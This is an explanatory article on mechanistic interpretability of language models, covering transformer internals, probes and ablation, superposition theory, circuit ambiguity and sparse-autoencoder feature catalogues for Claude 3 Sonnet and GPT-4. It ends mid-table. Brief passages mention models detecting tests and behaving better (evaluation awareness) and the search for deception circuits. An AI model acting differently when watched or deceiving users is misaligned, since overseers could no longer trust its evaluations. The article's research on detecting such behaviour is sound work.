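# Mechanistic interpretability of production language models: how far it has got and why insight is hard to extract

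## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Today it mainly studies large language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but nobody chooses what any individual number does. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the approach from image networks to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and compared the work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

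*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains why judging a model by its answers alone, as most people do, is not enough. Two models may give the same answers on a test even though one uses a sound general method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Benchmark questions also leak into training data and inflate scores. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

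### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all production models, meaning large language models that companies release to users, are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

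A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Its activations are numbers it computes from those weights and a particular text while it runs, so they change with every word.

For every token position the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as the embedding, a learned set of numbers for that token, and each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step before each read, the stream after layer *n* is:

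embedding + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer *n*)

The final state of the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split it into contributions from individual components. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

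Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" from the stream at the current position and compares it with a "key" from that position and each earlier one. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, takes a weighted average of the "values" from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head computes where to take information from separately from what information to carry, so researchers can study each by itself.

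The other half of a layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of neurons and processes each position separately. A classic neuron uses a list of input weights to compute a weighted sum of the stream, then passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a list of output weights by this activation and adds the products to the stream. Current models mostly use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the stream, pass one through the function and multiply the result by the other. A gated neuron therefore has two lists of input weights to interpret, and its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so one neuron may do different jobs at the two extremes.

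Many large models also split the feed-forward block into separate blocks called "experts", only a few of which run on each token. One example is *Kimi K3*, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active on a given token, and 93 layers with 96 attention heads each. The stream is 7,168 numbers wide. In all but one layer, a routing step picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and these run alongside 2 shared experts. Each expert has 3,072 neurons, so the model has about 250 million neurons in total.

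The unembedding follows the last layer. It has a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary (160,000 tokens in Kimi K3). The model multiplies the final stream by each list and sums the products to get that token's score, or logit. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities. In a transformer with no layers, the embedding would go straight to this step, and the model could predict the next token only from the present one. Every larger transformer still contains this direct path, which seems to supply pairs such as "Obama" after "Barack", according to Elhage and colleagues.

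Current models depart from this textbook design. Kimi K3, for example, uses what SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, classes as linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. This form of attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of positions. Moonshot AI also changed how information passes between layers, using a component it named Attention Residuals in its *Kimi K3* announcement, so the plain sum above is a simplification for this model. Researchers may need to rework tools built for the textbook transformer before applying them to current models.

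### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers have turned from neurons to features as the unit of explanation because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons are harder to label than one that was active only on the word "blue" and made the model write more or less about blue when changed would be. A feature, in the usual sense, is a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across many numbers) that stands for one concept or property of the input. Barez and colleagues define the term more loosely, as any geometric structure that tracks a concept and affects behaviour, because some concepts seem to lie along curves.

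A circuit is a set of connected features, neurons or attention heads that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, one head records at each position which token came before, a later head uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier B, and the model predicts C.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Dimensions in the residual stream are certainly scarce. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer of typical proportions, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives a ratio above 300 counting only the experts that run on a given token, and above 17,000 counting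 all of them. This scarcity does not prove superposition, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Reading and changing an activation

Four operations recur throughout the field, and an invented model small enough to check by hand can illustrate all of them. Its residual stream holds two numbers per position. The prompts are "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is". After a middle layer, the stream at the word "cabinet" holds (−1, 7) for the *keys* prompt and (−7, −1) for the *key* prompt. The rest of the model computes the lead of "are" over "is" in the final scores as 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, which is 5 for *keys* and −5 for *key*. If these are the only two possible next words, a lead of 5 means odds of about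 148 to 1 in favor of "are".

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen property from a model's activations. For example, they would collect activations from many sentences, label each sentence's subject singular or plural, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. In this example, each activation has two numbers and a good fit is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives a positive result for plural subjects and combines both numbers because neither encodes the property alone.

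Ablation removes a component or direction to see what changes. Ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it, which is (3, 4) for *keys* and (−3, −4) for *key*. This leaves (−4, 3) for both prompts, so the lead falls to zero and the two verbs become equally likely. Whatever else the activation encoded remains.

Patching replaces an activation in one run with a value from another. A researcher runs the *keys* prompt but replaces the activation at this layer and position with (−7, −1), the value recorded from the *key* prompt. The lead drops from 5 to −5. The effect size is the measured quantity in the normal run minus its value in the patched run, here 5 − (−5) = 10.

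Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour. A common method for finding the direction is to average the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples without it. With one example of each, the direction is (6, 8). Adding it to the activation for the *key* prompt gives (−1, 7), and the model writes "are" after a singular subject. In this toy case, patching in the *keys* value gives the same activation. In a real model, a patch carries over everything that differs between the two prompts, and a steering direction may move several features at once.

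The example also shows why a probe by itself explains little. Suppose the stream had a third number, which was +2 when the subject ended in "s" and −2 when it did not, and no later layer used it. A probe that read only this number would identify plurals perfectly among regular nouns, but it would fail on "the children", and ablating the number would change nothing. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. Ablation, in turn, can make information look unused when the model does use it. If the model keeps a second copy elsewhere, removing one copy may leave the output intact.

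### What counts as an insight

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By this standard, an insight is an explanation that predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internals, so a plausible label for a feature does not count until it has passed such a test.

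For the toy model, the explanation would be that the subject's number is represented along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and that later layers use it to choose the verb. This explanation makes predictions for untested cases. "The children" should give a positive reading. If the direction represents number in general, steering should also change "was" to "were", without changing the colour the model gives the cabinet.

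Researchers test whether a proposed mechanism is necessary (the behaviour disappears when they remove it), sufficient (the behaviour remains when they replace everything else with values from another run) and specific (unrelated behaviour does not change). A fair test also ablates random components of the same size for comparison, since almost any damage has some effect. Real circuits seldom pass cleanly. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no study for the figure. An explanation that passes can still be incomplete. They describe how one team explained the way small networks learn group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic), a second found that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both had missed part of it.

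### Three goals

Much disagreement about how far the field has got comes from running together three different goals.

The most ambitious goal is to explain the whole model by reverse-engineering it into parts, saying what each part does, and checking the account. Sharkey and colleagues call these steps decomposition, description and validation. Only a nearly complete account could support a claim that a model lacks something, such as a mechanism for deceiving its users, and nobody has produced one for a production model. Researchers who have searched part of a model can report only on that part. Barez and colleagues recommend stating this limit explicitly, for example by reporting "no deception circuit" among the components with the top tenth of scores rather than claiming that no deception circuit exists.

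Explaining one behaviour is a narrower goal. A researcher picks something the model does, such as matching verbs to subjects, and looks for the circuit that produces it. The evidence may come from a dataset of prompts that call for the behaviour or from a single prompt. A circuit found from a single prompt can be very detailed, but the model may handle other prompts differently.

Detecting a single property requires even less understanding. A company that wants an alarm when users seek help with weapons needs a reliable signal in the activations, but it doesn't need to know how the model computes that signal or what later layers do with it. A probe is often enough. Because this approach searches the network for a concept people already have, it cannot find problems nobody thought to look for. It also doesn't explain the behavior it detects. A very accurate lie detector would be valuable,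 but it wouldn't show why the model lies.

### What a production model adds

The most obvious difficulty is size. Methods that trace computation in fine detail need a lot of computing power even on modest models. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of sparse substitute network for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours, and Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many weights.

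Longer texts take more work to explain, because every token position has its own activations. Kimi K3 accepts 1,048,576 tokens at once, and recording the residual stream after each of its 93 layers for a text that long would produce about 700 billion numbers. Current models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Most circuit methods explain the scores for one next token. They can show why the model wrote a particular word in its reasoning, given everything before it, but they don't yet provide a good way to summarise a computation that runs over thousands of words.

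All four operations require access to the model's activations, and ablation, patching and steering also require changing them while the model runs. The companies behind the leading closed models sell text output but keep the weights secret, so outsiders generally cannot repeat the experiments that the companies' own staff can run. Most published research on the internals of closed models comes from the companies that built them.

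Outside researchers work on open-weight models instead. Kimi K3 lets them study a very large one, but its weights take up around 1.4 terabytes in the four-bit format that SemiAnalysis lists, far more than fits in any single chip's memory. Much published work uses smaller models like Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights.

How useful open models are as substitutes for closed ones depends on how similar separately trained models are. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the view that models converge on similar algorithms, since the same attention patterns and circuits recur across models and sizes. They find much less support for the stronger view that internal representations also converge, and the similarity measures behind that view have proved fragile. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a closed model has the same kinds of mechanism as an open one, but someone with access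 to the closed model would have to find any particular direction or probe again.

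## Theory and small experiments on why networks tangle

Superposition would explain why one neuron responds to unrelated things, but nobody can check directly whether a production model has packed its features together, because nobody has a list of the true features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

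### Five features in two dimensions

Each example in the data is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, adding b shifts each result by a learned constant (a bias), and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance Iᵢ, since some features help a real model's predictions much more than others.

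Without the ReLU, the network gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues account for this with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from overlap, or interference, between their directions. In a linear network, representing an extra feature never reduces the total loss. A ReLU changes this because, when only one feature is present, a feature that overlaps negatively with it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the overlap adds no loss.

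Whether the network stores more features than it has dimensions depends on sparsity. The team trained it on five features of varying importance with m = 2. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. A negative bias can cancel the positive overlaps if the directions are slightly longer to compensate. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature at full strength comes back perfectly. Two at once do not:

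| Features present (value 1) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both features that were present disappear and an absent one appears. The network can tolerate such mistakes at 90% sparsity because only about 8% of examples contain more than one feature. It could not tolerate them if all five features were always present.

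A feature's importance and frequency determine whether it gets its own dimension, shares one with other features or goes unstored. The toy networks switch between these outcomes abruptly. In a similar toy model, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition.

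### Interference in thousands of dimensions

A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. The squares of a unit direction's m coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random direction has size 1/√m, which is also the typical overlap between two random directions. This overlap is 1/64, or 0.016, for m = 4,096, a common stream width for models with about 8 billion weights.

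Overlaps with several active features add up, but positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of active features. If k other features are active at strength 1, the noise on any one reading is about √(k/m). With k = 100 and m = 4,096, this is 0.16.

Noise of this size can cause many false detections, even though a feature reads 1 when present. Suppose the model has a million features and a later layer treats any reading above 0.5 as "present". If the noise follows a bell curve, an absent feature crosses that threshold about once in 1,500 readings. This produces nearly 700 false detections per token, compared with 100 real ones. With 30 active features instead of 100, the noise falls to 0.09 and false detections almost disappear. The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the number stored. A researcher who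 reads a feature by measuring the activation along its direction gets the same noise.

Trained directions aren't random, so 0.16 is only a rough guide. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together were at right angles when there was room, and features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. When there wasn't enough room, two features that always occurred together could merge into one direction representing their sum. A direction that researchers find in a real model may likewise represent several things that usually occur together in the training text.

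### Why computing is harder than storing

The network described so far only has to reproduce its input. A language model must also combine features into new ones that later layers can use.

In a simple test, Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and would cover only 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when features were present at least 30% of the time, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when they were present one time in a thousand. In one such network, the team found a neuron that handled two features unequally and a second neuron that suppressed the resulting errors. The second neuron would be hard to label in a large model because its function is to correct another neuron's output.

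Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the harder task of computing, for every pair among m features, whether both are present. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A later layer checks a particular pair by averaging all the neurons that read both features. A third feature can activate some of these neurons by mistake, but the averaging dilutes its effect. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as m to the power 2/3, compared with m² for one neuron per pair. No neuron in this design represents a particular pair, and removing one neuron would barely change any answer.

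These small errors become part of the next layer's input. To run many such steps in sequence, Hänni and colleagues had to add layers that only correct errors. They also showed that a feature can be perfectly separable, so that a probe classifies every example correctly, while the gap between "present" and "absent" is too narrow for any following MLP layer to combine the feature with another. A successful probe therefore doesn't even establish that the next layer could use the feature.

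Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on how much a network of a given size can compute. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange F features into any order, depending on how its weights are set. There are F! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(F!) bits, which is roughly F log F. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, and if each holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(F log F). For a million features, that is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constant factors. Storing the features without computing on them can take far fewer neurons, a number proportional to log F. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The same limit applies to pairwise logical operations, and a slightly different argument extends it to networks that make some errors.

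This limit is fairly good news for interpretability, because earlier theory allowed the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But a layer a few thousand neurons wide could still hold millions of features.

### From toy networks to production models

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each independently reproduced some of the central results. Redwood's group also found that the boundaries between outcomes change considerably with other activation functions, which matters because most production models use gated neurons rather than plain ReLUs.

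These experiments don't show how much superposition a production model contains. The toy data had a known list of features, mostly independent and equally rare, and real text comes with no such list. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their networks matched what others had seen in real ones, such as layers that mix clean and polysemantic neurons, but other causes could produce the same mixture. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other neat shapes. They also argued that mixture-of-experts models should need less superposition, because running only a few experts per token allows more neurons for the same compute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that superposition caused the polysemantic neurons that first led the field to the idea.

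Adler and Shavit's limit carries over more securely to production models, because it is a theorem that holds for any network, whatever its size or design, that must be able to perform the given tasks. But it is only an upper bound, and a real model may compute far fewer features than it allows.

### Tangled connections

Suppose someone had a complete and correct list of a model's features. The connections between them could still be very hard to follow.

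In a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, information at each layer can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer by staying in the residual stream, which gives 33 options. Over 32 layers, that makes 33³², or about 4 × 10⁴⁸, routes through the model, without counting MLPs or the choice of token positions. The 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues expands the output of an attention-only transformer into a sum with one term for each route.

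Most of the terms may be negligible. A head reads only a small share of the directions in the stream, so it may pick up little of what an earlier head wrote. On a given text, many heads also attend to positions that hold nothing relevant. These losses multiply along a route. If each head passes on 1% of a signal, three heads in a row pass on a millionth. But many small terms can add up, and almost 7 trillion routes use exactly five heads. Researchers therefore can't assume that the long routes are negligible. They have to propose a small set of components, ablate everything else and check whether the behaviour survives.

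Superposition adds connections that have no purpose. If two features overlap by 0.31, a neuron that reads the first also picks up 31% of the second. Tracing the weights would show a link from the second feature to that neuron, although the link may have survived training only because the two features rarely occur together. A useful weight can also belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher CarolusRenniusVitellius, argues that the problem is more basic, because the field has no clear account of what separates one circuit from another.

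### Several explanations that all pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether a proposed circuit that survives the tests must be the mechanism. They used networks small enough that they could try every possibility, starting with one that had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

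The team first searched the network for circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, in every way consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that track its intermediate steps. They tested this causally, by changing a step in the algorithm, making the matching change in the neurons, and comparing the outputs. The team tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

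As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. By the first method, no network had only one explanation. These counts are too low because the team skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing a network on all of them rules out few explanations of how it works. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Production models do far more than that, so the ambiguity might shrink further in them. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody has shown that the ambiguity disappears at scale, and the team argues that anyone who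 expects it to should explain why.

Ambiguity is harmless when two explanations always make the same predictions, because they are then equally useful for prediction. Physicists accept this when they use different formulations of classical mechanics. Ambiguity is dangerous when two explanations agree on every test so far but disagree about an untried input, because a safety claim has to cover such inputs. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity in these experiments either.

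A related failure is to find a mechanism that training did not create. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding features) and even causal tests gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon's brain scan. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a probe read off whether any given pair of features is present, which suggests one way this can happen. One safeguard is to run the same method on an untrained network and see whether it appears to succeed there too.

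Even small networks can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has published a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Hilton reported in *AlgZoo* (2026) that the largest one its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have not fully understood one with 432 weights, despite substantial effort. Their standard of full understanding is stricter than most researchers use, but it is close to what the field's most ambitious goal would require for models billions of times larger.

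### Training the tangle away

Training networks differently might prevent tangling. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

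The team wrote 20 simple tests, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

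The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this explanation is right, the average should fall in a very long list and the model should close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this and found that long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which is some evidence that sparse and dense models solve the problem in similar ways. Knowing the mechanism revealed a mistake that the original test did not cover, which is the kind of insight the field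 is seeking.

The team examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, few enough to trace without knowing the task in advance. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the team doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing its task. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

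A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser makes it worse at prediction. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best models.

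They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges", small learned maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. Changing the quotation-type channel in the sparse model and sending the change across the bridge made a four-layer dense model much more likely to write the other quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. As with any substitute model, a sparse copy may not compute things the same way as its original. For large models, the team suggests it would be less demanding to build a sparse copy for one narrow matter, such as deception, than for everything the model can do.

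The company Guide Labs has applied a less demanding approach to a much larger model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights. A diffusion language model learns by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The team first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then placed a "concept module" between the last transformer layer and the unembedding, and trained the model to express its state there in terms of these concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the library misses. Each word's final score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. A user can steer the model by turning a concept up or down.

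This sacrifices far less efficiency than weight sparsity does. The concept module takes up 4% of the weights. Across training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, adding it caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant with scale, and the larger models sent more of their predictions through the named concepts. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects the shorter training as well as the module, so the scaling runs are a better measure of how much efficiency the module loses.

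It requires fewer resources partly because it explains less. Madsen and colleagues can identify which concepts raised a word's score, and which parts of the input and the training data bear on it, but they do not extract circuits. It is still as hard as in any other transformer to work out how the layers below the module arrived at those concepts.

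## Cataloguing the features of production models

If superposition makes neurons hard to label, researchers can look for the overlapping directions instead. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training the SAE leaves the original model unchanged. Researchers call every direction in the dictionary a feature, including the many that match no concept a person can name.

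### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation x at one token position, for example the residual stream after a middle layer, and processes it in two steps:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x′ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The encoder uses a list of weights eᵢ and a bias bᵢ to compute a strength fᵢ for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant c. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers, so many different sums would reproduce x equally well, and training needs a rule that favours sums with few terms. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) put this rule into the loss function:

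loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and long directions.

An invented dictionary with three features shows the steps. The activations have two numbers, and the directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights are 2.5 times these directions, each bias is −7.5, and c is zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes:

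| Feature | Weighted sum | After adding the bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3.5 | −4 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5. The sum 6A + 5C also gives (3, 4), but its loss is 1.1, so training favours B alone.

The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Lowering B's strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) judged that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

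Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by replacing the penalty with a rule called TopK, under which the encoder keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. In the example, an encoder that measured x along each direction would get 3, 5 and 1.4, and with k = 1 it would keep only the 5. TopK lets researchers choose the number of active features directly. It also forces every token to use the same number, which is probably wasteful, since some tokens need more features than others.

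A dictionary can have a low loss and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token, by having a separate entry for every possible activation.

### Labelling a feature and testing the label

Training produces feature directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of text with a feature's strength marked on each token and asked for a short explanation. In a separate session, Claude received only the explanation and predicted the feature's strength on text it had not seen. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual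 strengths.

A feature's label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well, although the feature was inactive for most other uses of the word. They expect this problem to grow with dictionary size, because features in larger dictionaries are more specific.

Templeton and colleagues checked a few labels more closely. One of their features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024, seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had a stronger Claude model rate how well the text fitted this label for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. Nearly all the strong activations fitted, but weak ones often came from text about related things, such as other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to check whether the feature responds every time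 the bridge comes up, because the team had no unbiased way of generating text about a concept. As a basic test, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature was the most active one in each.

The next test is steering, in which researchers "clamp" a feature, or hold its strength at a chosen value while the model runs. In the three-feature example, clamping B at 10 instead of 5 would add another (3, 4) to the activation. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so if the output changes as the label would lead us to expect, that change is new evidence for the label. When the team clamped the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural strength, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

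The team examined a feature for errors in code more thoroughly. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and on text passed to a function that expected a number. When the team clamped the feature high on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. Both effects fit the feature's label. But clamping usually pushes a feature well beyond the strengths it reaches on real text (three to ten times its maximum in these cases), so it is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does.

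### From a toy model to Claude and GPT-4

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published a study of a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on those neurons' activations at 8 billion token positions, and their main dictionary had 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the feature was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

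One of the researchers compared features with neurons in general by rating samples of both on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not guess what a typical neuron represented. The team also replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons normally provide, and 94.5% with a dictionary of 131,072 features. These percentages somewhat overstate the method's success, because the team found that a model trained from scratch with a much smaller neuron layer could score about as high.

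It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a production model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported training three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model, including features for sarcasm, inner conflict, flattery and security flaws in code. Some responded to images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

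Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which had about 12 million working features out of 34 million.

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 followed in June 2024. It had 16 million features and was trained on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7%, mainly by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and by training dead features to predict what the live ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

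They also proposed a more demanding measure of what the reconstruction loses. When they ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the older measure, which sets its zero point by deleting the activations, but almost any reconstruction scores well on that measure because deleting the whole residual stream ruins the model's predictions.

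| | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
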